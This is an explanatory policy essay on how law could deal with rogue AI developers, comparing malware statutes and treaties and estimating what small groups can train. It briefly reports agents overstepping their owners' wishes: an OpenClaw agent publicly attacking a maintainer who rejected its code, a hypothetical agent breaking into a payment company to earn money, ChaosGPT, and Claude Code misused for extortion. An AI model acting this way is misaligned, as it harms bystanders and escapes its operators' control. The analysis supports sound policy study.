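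Much of the defence against malware depends on catching a copy, and this is where the analogy with AI is most misleading. A worm has to reach the victim's computer to do any harm, but a fraudster can run a fine-tuned model privately and send the victim only the email it wrote, so investigators may have no copy to study. If they did seize a model with altered goals, they would find no suspicious line of code, only billions of numbers that differ a little from the originals. They would have to run the model and test how it behaved.

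Security researchers publish flaws so that other people can fix them, and Pistono and Yampolskiy cited this custom to justify their own paper. But they left out any details that would help a criminal, unless those details were obvious or quick to fix. This sensible rule implies that the custom works only when repairs are quick. Repairs are often slow for software that volunteers maintain, and nobody can patch a disease or a model that other people have already downloaded.

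The damage from malware has been large but survivable. In 2021 a ransomware attack led the Colonial Pipeline Company to shut down its network, which affected petrol supplies and prices, and the company reportedly paid a ransom of over $4 million. The FBI received 800,944 complaints of cybercrime in 2022, with potential losses of more than $10.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those losses were about 0.04% of the American economy, though they include much besides malware and leave out victims who never complained. No malware has come close to causing devastation in Bostrom's sense. This is weak evidence about AI, however, because malware could not have helped its author make a pathogen.

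The difference in legitimate uses matters most for the law. Hardly anyone would lose anything if people stopped writing worms, but a ban on general-purpose AI would take away a tool that more than a billion people use, nearly all of them for lawful purposes. Lawmakers have faced a smaller version of this problem with programs that test networks for weaknesses, which can also help somebody break into them.

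### What malware law punishes

The American law on computer crime came about partly because of a film about an amateur. In *WarGames* (1983), a high-school student connects to the computer that controls the country's nuclear weapons, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a world war. President Reagan saw the film and asked his advisers whether this could happen. In 1984, a congressional report mentioned the film, and Congress passed the first major federal law on computer crime. Congress has amended the law many times since, and its main provisions now form the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code.

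Under this Act, writing a virus is not in itself a crime. The provision most relevant to malware punishes people who knowingly send out a program and thereby intentionally damage a computer without permission. A prosecutor has to prove both the knowledge and the intent. Lesser offences cover people who intentionally enter a computer without permission and cause damage they didn't intend.

Britain also punishes the spreading of malware, under section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, and a 2006 law added section 3A to cover the tools themselves. Section 3A, listed under *Computer misuse offences* on the official legislation website, applies to anyone who makes or adapts an "article" intending it to help with a computer crime. Supplying one is also an offence if the supplier merely believes that a criminal is likely to use it. The original text, in *Making, supplying or obtaining articles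 for use in computer misuse offences*, covered people who obtained a tool in order to pass it on. The current version also covers people who obtain one for their own crimes.

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025 edition), the Budapest Convention of 2001, requires its members to create a similar offence. The offence covers people who make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into, spying on or damaging computers, provided they intend that use.

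| Offence | What the offender must know or intend | Maximum prison sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| US: sending a program that damages a computer | Knows about the sending and intends the damage | 10 years, or life for knowingly or recklessly causing a death |
| US: entering a computer and recklessly damaging it | Intends the entry and is aware of the risk of damage | 5 years |
| US: entering a computer and causing damage and loss | Intends the entry | 1 year |
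| UK, section 3: impairing a computer by an unauthorised act | Knows that the act is unauthorised, and intends the harm or is reckless about it | 10 years |
| UK, section 3A: making or adapting a tool | Intends criminal use | 2 years |
| UK, section 3A: supplying a tool | Intends criminal use or believes it is likely | 2 years |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6: making or distributing a tool | Intends criminal use | Each country decides |

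The five-year and ten-year American sentences require a serious consequence, such as $5,000 in losses or damage to ten computers within a year. The British text in the Cyber Policy Portal allows life imprisonment where an act causes or risks serious damage to national security or certain kinds of serious damage to human welfare. Section 3A, by contrast, treats making a tool as a minor act of preparation, so British law reserves its heavy sentences for using one. That is reasonable if most tools do limited damage, but it would be an odd way to punish someone who built a model to help with mass murder.

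American prosecutors can prosecute toolmakers indirectly, by charging them with conspiracy or with helping someone else's crime. Besides Blackshades, the Congressional Research Service's examples include Marcus Hutchins, who pleaded guilty in 2019 to creating and distributing Kronos, a program that steals bank details. Another is a member of a North Korean hacking team, charged in 2018 over a scheme that included the ransomware WannaCry, though he is unlikely to appear in an American court. These charges work better against makers who have customers or partners than against someone who writes a tool alone and posts it for free, because a prosecutor still has to connect the author with a crime.

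The Budapest Convention's drafters debated at length how to treat tools that have both lawful and criminal uses. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, they wanted to prevent a black market in hacking tools by punishing some acts "at the source", before anyone breaks into a computer. The report cites the 1929 treaty against counterfeiting money as a precedent. Prosecutors could hardly ever have proved a case if the convention covered only tools made exclusively for crime, while covering every tool a criminal might use would have made guilt depend entirely on the maker's intent. The drafters settled on requiring both that a tool's main purpose be criminal and that the accused have criminal intent. Tools for authorised security testing are exempt. A country can also join without adopting most of Article 6, which contains these rules, as long as it punishes people who distribute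 stolen passwords and similar access codes.

The compromise works poorly for general-purpose AI. Kimi K3 is plainly not designed primarily for crime, while a model that a gang has fine-tuned to break into hospital networks plainly is. A model whose refusals somebody has removed falls between the two, because it will help with a break-in but also with a crime novel or a security test. The *Explanatory Report* says the "primarily" test will exclude most tools that have both legal and criminal uses, and a model without refusals may well be one of them.

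Article 6 also applies only to tools for attacking computers and data. The convention deals with computer fraud elsewhere, so a model fine-tuned to write fraudulent emails would be outside the article, as would one for designing pathogens. Other criminal laws cover fraud and biological weapons, but they weren't written with the makers of such models in mind. The word "program" might not cover a model's weights, because they are numbers that a program loads. Section 3A avoids this problem by including data as well as programs.

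The newest treaty is the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Its Article 11, on misuse of devices, closely follows Article 6 of the Budapest Convention. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Chart UN Cybercrime Convention Budapest Convention and Second Additional Protocol* (2025) shows that the two treaties' definitions of electronic data are also very similar. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the new convention will take effect once 40 states have joined. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists 78 signatories, the latest from June 2026, but only three ratifications, by Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam. The signatories include China, Russia and North Korea, but the United States isn't on the list.

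Azerbaijan has limited its duties under Article 11 of the UN Cybercrime Convention by treating the making of a hacking tool as a crime only if serious harm results. This largely defeats the purpose of punishing such acts before they cause harm. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that the signatories can't agree on how far outside groups may take part in the treaty's meetings. A UN meeting in January 2027 will nevertheless consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as an opening for Russia to promote state control of information. A treaty against malevolent AI would need many of the same governments to agree on something much harder to define than a virus.

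### Whom an intent test catches

Of the four invented developers introduced earlier, these laws most clearly cover the former laboratory engineer who fine-tunes a model for a ransomware gang. In Britain he commits an offence when he adapts the model, before the gang attacks anyone. In the United States he is probably guilty of conspiracy. Leaving the break-in to an agent would not protect him in Britain, because section 3 counts causing an act as doing it. Yampolskiy's worry that criminals will use AI to shield themselves from responsibility is therefore mostly unfounded where a prosecutor can prove what the criminal intended.

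Prosecutors could also charge a man who tells an agent to "ruin my old employer", although his order is vague. They would have to show that he wanted the agent to attack the company's computers and not, say, to write bad reviews.

The law is less clear about the person who removed the refusals from that man's model and published it. Suppose 10,000 people download the model and one in 1,000 plans a computer crime. The publisher can correctly believe that about ten users plan a crime, even though any particular user almost certainly doesn't. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a tool in the belief that it is likely to help with a crime, but doesn't specify whether a few criminals among thousands of users are enough. If they are, the publisher of any popular security tool may be guilty too.

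The three graduate students have told their agent to earn money and left it running over the holidays. Suppose it breaks into a payment company because that is the quickest way to earn money. The students didn't intend a crime when they built the agent, so section 3A doesn't apply. Section 3 covers recklessness about the damage, but only by someone who knows the act is unauthorised, and the students don't know about the break-in. The American offences apply only if the students intended damage or intentionally entered the company's computers, and they did neither. The shopkeeper whose agent threatens customers would have an even easier defence.

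Morris was guilty and the students aren't, although he didn't set out to do damage either, because he chose to break in and they didn't. He appealed on the ground that he hadn't intended the damage, but in 1991 the appeals court held that the government had to prove only that he had intended to enter other people's computers without permission. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 therefore stood. Congress later rewrote the provision, but the lesser offences still cover somebody who breaks in deliberately and is careless about the consequences. Ordinary malware rarely raises the question of whether anyone intended the break-in, because it does roughly what its author wrote. An agent that picks its own methods can do something that would be a crime for a person without anyone having intended it.

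Courts can interpret intent somewhat broadly. De Wit denied that he had wanted to cause damage, but the court found from his work in a computer shop and his large virus collection that he should have understood what would happen. A judge might reason similarly about an experienced AI engineer who ignored obvious warnings. That reasoning would be much less convincing against an amateur who didn't know better, and amateurs are the people who most need someone to check their work.

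Victims can't easily fill the gap by suing under the same Act. It lets them sue people who violate it, but expressly rules out claims for negligent software design. They may still have a claim under ordinary negligence law, although the students are unlikely to have enough money to compensate a payment company.

### Opposite conclusions from the same history

Supporters of controls on AI developers can point out that malware law in at least some countries already punishes people for making a tool with criminal intent. A crime of creating malevolent AI would extend this principle to a more dangerous tool. Passing the law early might also matter. In May 2000 a young man in the Philippines released ILOVEYOU, a worm more destructive than de Wit's, and prosecutors dropped the charges because the country had no suitable law. If AI could do irreparable damage, a government would need a law in place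 before the first such case.

A crime that requires intent would still not cover careless developers, so some people want to require a licence before anyone builds a powerful system. A licensing authority wouldn't have to prove what a developer intended, and it could require a spending limit or a test before a system is left unattended. But malware law has no precedent for licensing, and the precedents that Anderljung and colleagues cite come from other fields.

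Opponents of licensing draw on the same history. Governments never licensed programmers, and they let people publish security tools. Software makers learned to send patches automatically, email services learned to filter attachments, and police arrested some of the people who did harm. A worm like de Wit's would have much more trouble getting through a modern mail filter. The freedom to experiment also produced defenders such as Hutchins, who wrote Kronos and later became famous for stopping the spread of WannaCry in 2017. Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably take this history as a model for AI.

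Malware still shuts down pipelines and costs billions of dollars a year, so it is contained only in the sense that society has absorbed the losses and improved its defences after each outbreak. Defenders needed many failures to get this far, and someone was always left to learn from them. The same approach could work for AI agents that steal money or break into networks, but not for a home-made pathogen.

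AI might cause a worse disaster than malware, but that doesn't make criminal law more effective. Laws against malware didn't prevent a worldwide market in it and did little about malware writers whose governments protected them. A rogue developer willing to risk a murder charge is unlikely to worry about a separate charge for building the model. The main benefit of criminalizing its creation would be to let the police act before an attack, if they found out about the model in time.

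The comparison with programmers is also a stronger argument against licensing everyone who fine-tunes a model or builds an agent than against licensing the few companies that can train a frontier model. The broader licence would be much like licensing everyone who writes software, with the same enormous number of harmless people to supervise. But training a frontier model can take 29,000 specialised chips, and writing a virus has never required hardware on that scale.

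## What small developers can build now, and how fast that changes

The cheapest home-trained chatbots cost about as much as a pair of shoes, while the most worrying models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Between those extremes, small groups have tried all four routes, with widely varying results.

### Training from scratch

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published nanochat, a short program that trains a chatbot from scratch. Training takes about four hours on eight rented H100 GPUs and costs about $100. Karpathy said that talking to the resulting model is like talking to a kindergartner. A run costing about $1,000 produces a more coherent model that can solve simple maths and coding problems. The $100 run uses about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one two-millionth of the compute in a frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

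CrowdGPT, a hobby project that trains on volunteers' computers, has published a model of similar size. Its weights take up one gigabyte, compared with 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3, and it can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which is a few pages of text. Building models like these is a good way to learn how training works, but a criminal would get far more help from a larger model that is free to download.

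Marin is much more ambitious. The project began at Stanford University and now belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit organisation. In August 2026 its team started to train a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The team had grown from one full-time employee to ten in a year. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that the training run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which contain 792 chips, for about three months, and takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Renting that much computing would cost $2.8 million to $5.6 million at the prices used earlier, $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour. Marin didn't have to pay because the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

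Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about eight times as much computing in 2023 as Open Athena's model, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of the best open-weight models when it came out in January 2026, took about twice as much as Open Athena's. So ten people with a generous donor can come close to a leading open-weight developer in computing, though they may not match it in quality. Open Athena expected pretraining to finish on December 1, and the team must then teach the model to follow instructions.

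Preparing for the run took longer than the run itself will. Marin's staff built their own tools for cleaning data and scheduling work across computers around the world. They first trained four smaller models, at about 1% of the cost of the final run. Huxiu reports that these tests exposed an instability, which the staff fixed before it could ruin the big model. Marin publishes its code, data recipe and training curves as it goes, including the failures, so the next team can skip much of that work. A rogue developer could use the recipe too, but would still need a few million dollars and someone willing to rent them hundreds of chips.

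### Pooling hardware

Ordinary training methods would be far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Sharing each adjustment of the weights would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 adjustments, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

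Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, avoided this problem by exchanging data rarely and sending very little of it. Each participant keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes. The participant's software then calculates how far each weight has moved. From every 4,096 of these changes it sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. That comes to

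64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits,

which is about 146 times less. The software stores whatever it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so a small but persistent change eventually gets through. Everybody downloads the others' changes, averages them and updates the shared model. The exchange takes about 70 seconds, and the chips spend nearly 95% of their time training.

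Covenant let anybody join, so it had to catch bad work. A program called a validator tested some of the submissions to see whether each one made the model better at predicting text. It also checked that each submission helped more with the data assigned to that participant than with other data, a test that anyone who copied another participant's work would fail. According to Long, checks like these would make sabotage by governments harder.

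The table compares four pooled runs. Training compute is roughly six operations per weight per token, and the last column uses the same rental prices as before.

| Run and organiser | Weights | Tokens of training text | Training compute | Same computing on rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | $60,000 to $125,000 |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | $300,000 to $600,000 |
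| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | $500,000 to $1 million |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | $27,000 to $54,000 |

Lidin and colleagues tested the first three on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%. INTELLECT-1 got 32.7%, and the version of Consilience they tested got 24.2%, about what guessing would score. Covenant-72B got 67.1%, slightly more than the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in July 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B is real progress for pooled training, but it came about two and a half years after Llama 2 70B, which was itself weaker than GPT-4.

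Covenant's participants weren't hobbyists either. Each had to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At least 70 took part over the whole run, and about 17 contributed to a typical round.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lets ordinary people help train an AI model. It splits the model into seven consecutive parts, and each participant holds only one, so a gaming card has enough memory to take part. Over 40 days, 330 contributors helped to train Pluralis-8B, mostly with consumer graphics cards. There were 669 arrivals and 607 departures, and the software rerouted work around the gaps. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a data centre with H100 chips would have. The engineering is impressive, but about 19 H100s could have done the same training in the same time.

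So pooling doesn't give outsiders cheap training. Somebody with $54,000 could have rented the chips for Pluralis-8B instead. The advantage of a pool is that no rental company can ask what the chips are for or cancel the contract, which matters more to a rogue developer than to most amateurs. But it is hard to recruit hundreds of strangers for a secret project. The method might be more useful to three or four gangs that already trust each other, each with a rack of chips, than to a public network.

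These networks also have people in charge, at least for now, whom a regulator could order to stop. Long's No-Off Problem assumes there are no such people. In Agora, one central program called the Authorizer admits every machine, and Pluralis hosts the services that save and monitor the model. Covenant coordinated its run on Bittensor, a blockchain network, and later left after accusing one of Bittensor's founders of asserting control over Covenant's part of the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*.

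In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest models trained on computers pooled over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier models such as Grok 4. The computing used in pooled runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the frontier. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because the projects would have to find enough hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, had enough at its peak to do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about what GPT-4 took. The machines in the Bitcoin network cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that pooled training could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

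Pooled computing is also less efficient than a single data centre. Epoch AI cites experiments in which spreading training over eight sites instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as one data centre to get the same result. There is also little sign that the twentyfold growth has continued, since Covenant-72B, from March 2026, used only about 1.7 times as much computing as Consilience, one of the largest runs Epoch AI counted in 2025.

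Pooling computers suits reinforcement learning better than pretraining, because much of the work is having a model attempt thousands of problems, which separate computers can do without exchanging much data. Even groups that aim to train models without big companies often start from a big company's model. To make INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect pooled more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had pretrained. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes a similar plan for a 36-billion-weight model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

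### Modified models and agents

The best-known early cases were mostly for show. In April 2023 somebody instructed Auto-GPT, the free AI agent program that Bengio wrote about, to destroy humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. It searched the web for powerful nuclear weapons, tried to enlist another AI agent, which refused, and posted boastful messages on Twitter, but it never came close to harming anyone.

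WormGPT, a chatbot that would write fraudulent emails and malware for paying subscribers, went on sale on a hacking forum a few months later. Its seller said he had built it on GPT-J, a free model from 2021. He closed it that August, complaining of too much publicity. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services called WormGPT and found that both ran on other companies' models, one on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

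Some evidence suggests that criminals were unimpressed by AI at first. The security company Sophos looked at four criminal forums in 2023 and found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of them, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency in the same period. Many posters doubted that tools like WormGPT worked, and some suspected that the sellers were cheating their customers. These findings are a reason to doubt the advertisements for such tools, but they are three years old and concern models far weaker than today's. They also leave out people who use AI without posting about it.

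By 2025 the agents worked, and that August Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The agent helped choose what to steal and how much to demand. Anthropic was able to close the criminal's accounts because the model ran on its own servers.

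It is less clear how much longer criminals will need such a company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment from October 2026 with GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish security repairs before the updated browser reaches its users, so an attacker can study the repair and work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases and produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Experienced researchers ran the test, so it doesn't show that a novice could do the same. But a gang could easily afford $1,000, and no company could cut off criminals who were running their own copy of the weights.

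The cases caused by carelessness have been stranger than those caused by crime. In February 2026 an agent built with OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own computers, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice against AI. Nobody was hurt. The agent's owner had apparently not asked for the attack, so the case is much closer to that of the invented shopkeeper whose agent threatens customers than to ChaosGPT.

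Almost none of these people made a model. WormGPT's original seller came closest, but he started with someone else's weights. What small developers can do this way therefore depends on how good the available models are.

### How far behind the available models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurement of the lag between open-weight and closed models. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, on an index designed for comparing models over time, to when the open model's weights became public. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 2026, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, because Kimi was still the best open model and closed models had kept improving. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind when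 it came out on December 1.

Open models' lag behind closed ones grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops, so figures from release days understate the lag. Epoch AI averages over time and over many tests, and found a lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier calculation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. Since that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can.

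The estimated lag depends as much on the tests as on the dates. In the first half of 2026, open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, either deliberately or because the questions are all over the internet, and this seems to help open models more. Some of the gap between the two figures may arise because private tests understate what open models can do. Testers often have an outside company host an open model so that its developer never sees the questions, and hosts sometimes run models badly. Still, the longer figure is probably the better guide to what an outsider can do, because a fraudster or hacker needs a model that is good at more than test questions.

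It is hard to find a trend in these estimates. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb shows that the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. On the benchmarks just mentioned, by contrast, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew. The two DeepSeek models came out only a month apart, so one release can turn a record gap into a narrow one. Interconnects, Lambert's publication, judged that Kimi K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Dborin, in *Prediction*, forecast that a frontier open model would come out on December 3, 2026, the day on which Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

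People with ordinary hardware have to wait longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card, costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best from six to twelve months before. In July 2025, a 32-billion-weight model from the Korean company LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. People with more money can buy hardware between a gaming card and a data-center server. NVIDIA (2026) describes how to run what it calls frontier-class models on eight of its DGX Spark desktop computers, which together have about a terabyte of memory. That is too little for Kimi K3 but enough for most other open models.

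All these comparisons leave out the leading laboratories' unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An outsider is therefore further behind the laboratories than behind their customers, and this extra time helps defenders somewhat if the laboratories use it to warn them.

### Access without the ability to create

A lag of three months doesn't mean small developers are three months behind in making models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) as examples of open-weight developers, and all five are well-funded companies. Lambert separately lists developers that also publish their data and code, such as the research institute Ai2, Hugging Face and Marin. Mozilla checked 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full data recipe, so outsiders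 can use and modify those models but can't recreate them.

A model small enough to run at home can still take a great deal of computation to train. Qwen3 32B fits on a gaming card when compressed, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or some 560 years on one H100. Companies train small models on far more text than they need to because small models are cheaper to run for millions of customers. A hobbyist who downloads one benefits from that training without paying for it.

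Covenant-72B is a better measure of what outsiders can create, though even its participants had expensive hardware. In March 2026 it roughly matched a large company's model from July 2023. On that comparison, pooled training was more than two and a half years behind, while people could download models only a few months behind the best. If Moonshot, Alibaba and the rest stopped publishing weights, the three-month lag for downloadable models would start to grow at once. Outsiders would keep the models they had already downloaded, and their ability to train new ones would hardly change.

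This dependence makes the companies that publish weights more important to a regulator than the people who download them. It also makes outsiders' progress harder to predict, because that progress depends on business decisions. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, while the US government debated banning them and decided not to. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calls Kimi K3 by far the largest open-weight model at its release, almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, an increase in which hobbyists played no part.

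### When one chip would be enough

The gap in the ability to create should narrow as methods improve, and some arithmetic gives an idea of how fast. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second does about 1.3 × 10²² in a year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, therefore needs about 800 chip-years. If algorithmic progress divides that requirement by *g* every year, one chip can do the job in a year after a waiting time of

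*t* = ln 800 ÷ ln *g*.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that *g* is about 3. The estimates in Barnett's later *The Closing Window* range from 3 to 60, so 6 is still towards the cautious end. The table shows the waiting time for developers of different sizes, with a year's rent at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

| Chips for one year | Rent | Waiting time at threefold progress a year | Waiting time at sixfold |
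|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,000 to $26,000 | 6.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 10 | $130,000 to $260,000 | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 100 | $1.3 million to $2.6 million | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |

Better hardware shortens the wait a little. Barnett estimates that training performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Including that improvement, a developer who can afford one chip-year would wait 4.9 years at threefold annual progress and 3.3 years at sixfold.

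The leading laboratories will have more capable models by then, but the result still matters for any capability that becomes dangerous once a model reaches a fixed level. If a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today can help a novice make a pathogen, the calculation suggests that one person with a rented chip could train an equally dangerous model in the early 2030s.

The calculation assumes that a future model with 10 billion weights will be as capable as one with 290 billion today. By a common rule of thumb, efficient training uses about 20 tokens for each weight, so a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP suits a model with about 290 billion weights, while one chip-year suits a model with about 10 billion. Small models have caught up with much larger ones before on some tests. GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion weights, scored 31% on GPQA Diamond in 2023, according to figures that Epoch AI collected,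 and a model with 8 billion weights scored 61% two years later. But DeepSeek had made the small model by training one of Alibaba's on answers from R1, so it depended on two companies' expensive work. A single test of science questions is also weak evidence of how much a small model remembers or how well it copes with a long task.

### Whether the gains reach small developers

Published rates of algorithmic progress mostly describe training at a scale that no amateur can afford. Davidson used invented numbers to show how small runs can gain much less, and there is also some real evidence for this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure the effect of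 each. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total, and they estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

If small developers had gained a factor of 100 in those 11 years, or about 1.5-fold a year, somebody with one chip would have to wait about 16 years to train the 10²⁵ FLOP model, rather than four or six. This is probably too pessimistic, since small developers can also use better training data and distil other people's models. But the wait depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement, which nobody has tested well at the scale of one chip.

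For the middle of the range, Hall reports results from Marin. A newer design, which uses only part of the network for each token, should have made training 6.7 times faster than the team's earlier recipe, but on the chips they had it was 3.6 times faster. They measured this at 10²³ FLOP, which is about eight chip-years and a thousandth of the compute in a frontier run. So a group with a modest cluster can benefit substantially from recent methods, even though the team lost nearly half the predicted speedup in practice.

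Small developers might also discover new methods themselves. Barnett estimated how much computation went into the experiments that introduced 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Some needed very little, such as the experiments in the original transformer paper, which took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is roughly the computation needed to train a $100 nanochat, or about 28 hours on one H100. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them required many chips for a short time.

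Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on computing. Researchers could still have developed about half with no more than eight H100s, and also about half if total operations were capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that limits on computing are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much unless governments combine them with other measures. The finding is more credible because it is inconvenient for Barnett, who wants governments to restrict such progress.

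Barnett's findings do not show that eight chips are enough for a small group to keep up, because they cover only the experiments in published papers about ideas that worked. They leave out failed attempts, much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model, and the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testing a good idea can take little compute, but Denain and Wu's figures suggest that a developer has to test a great many ideas to find one.

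Developing new methods is also becoming more expensive. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computing, the computing required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which would cost $13 million to $26 million to rent for a year. At that price, most small developers would have to rely on published methods and freely available models.

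## Licences and criminal penalties for developers

Small developers depend on models and methods that richer ones publish, so a government can regulate the few publishers, the many people who download their work, or both. Most AI law now in force targets the publishers. A bill that two American lawmakers introduced in September 2026 would cover everyone, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

### What each kind of rule requires, and when

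A licence is permission that a developer must obtain in advance by convincing an official that its plans are safe enough. Going ahead without one is an offence even if nothing goes wrong. The law can require a licence before training, before release or both, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 for the most dangerous models.

Registration requires much less than a licence. The developer tells the government who it is and what it is building, and the government can't refuse to register it. Reporting duties usually begin around release, when a developer has to publish test results or a safety plan, and afterwards it must report any accidents. Liability applies only after somebody has suffered harm and sued.

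Liability is a weak threat to an amateur who has no money to pay damages. It may also do little to deter large companies at first. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that lawsuits over harm are much rarer in fields with a few large, well-funded actors, such as frontier AI, unless the harm is grievous. So developers might learn little from the courts until after the first disaster.

A licensing law could make rogue developers easier to convict, even though they won't apply for licences, because prosecutors might only have to prove that they trained a model without permission. The law would cover the careless graduate students as well as the engineer who works for a ransomware gang. But the police would have to find them first, and somebody fine-tuning a model on eight rented chips isn't easy to spot.

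### The law in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model on release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

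Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Only these larger companies can be fined, up to $1 million for each violation, although smaller developers above the 10²⁶ threshold have duties too.

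New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold, shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and requires large developers to register. Registration is already open. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three states' laws allows officials to refuse a developer permission to train or release a model.

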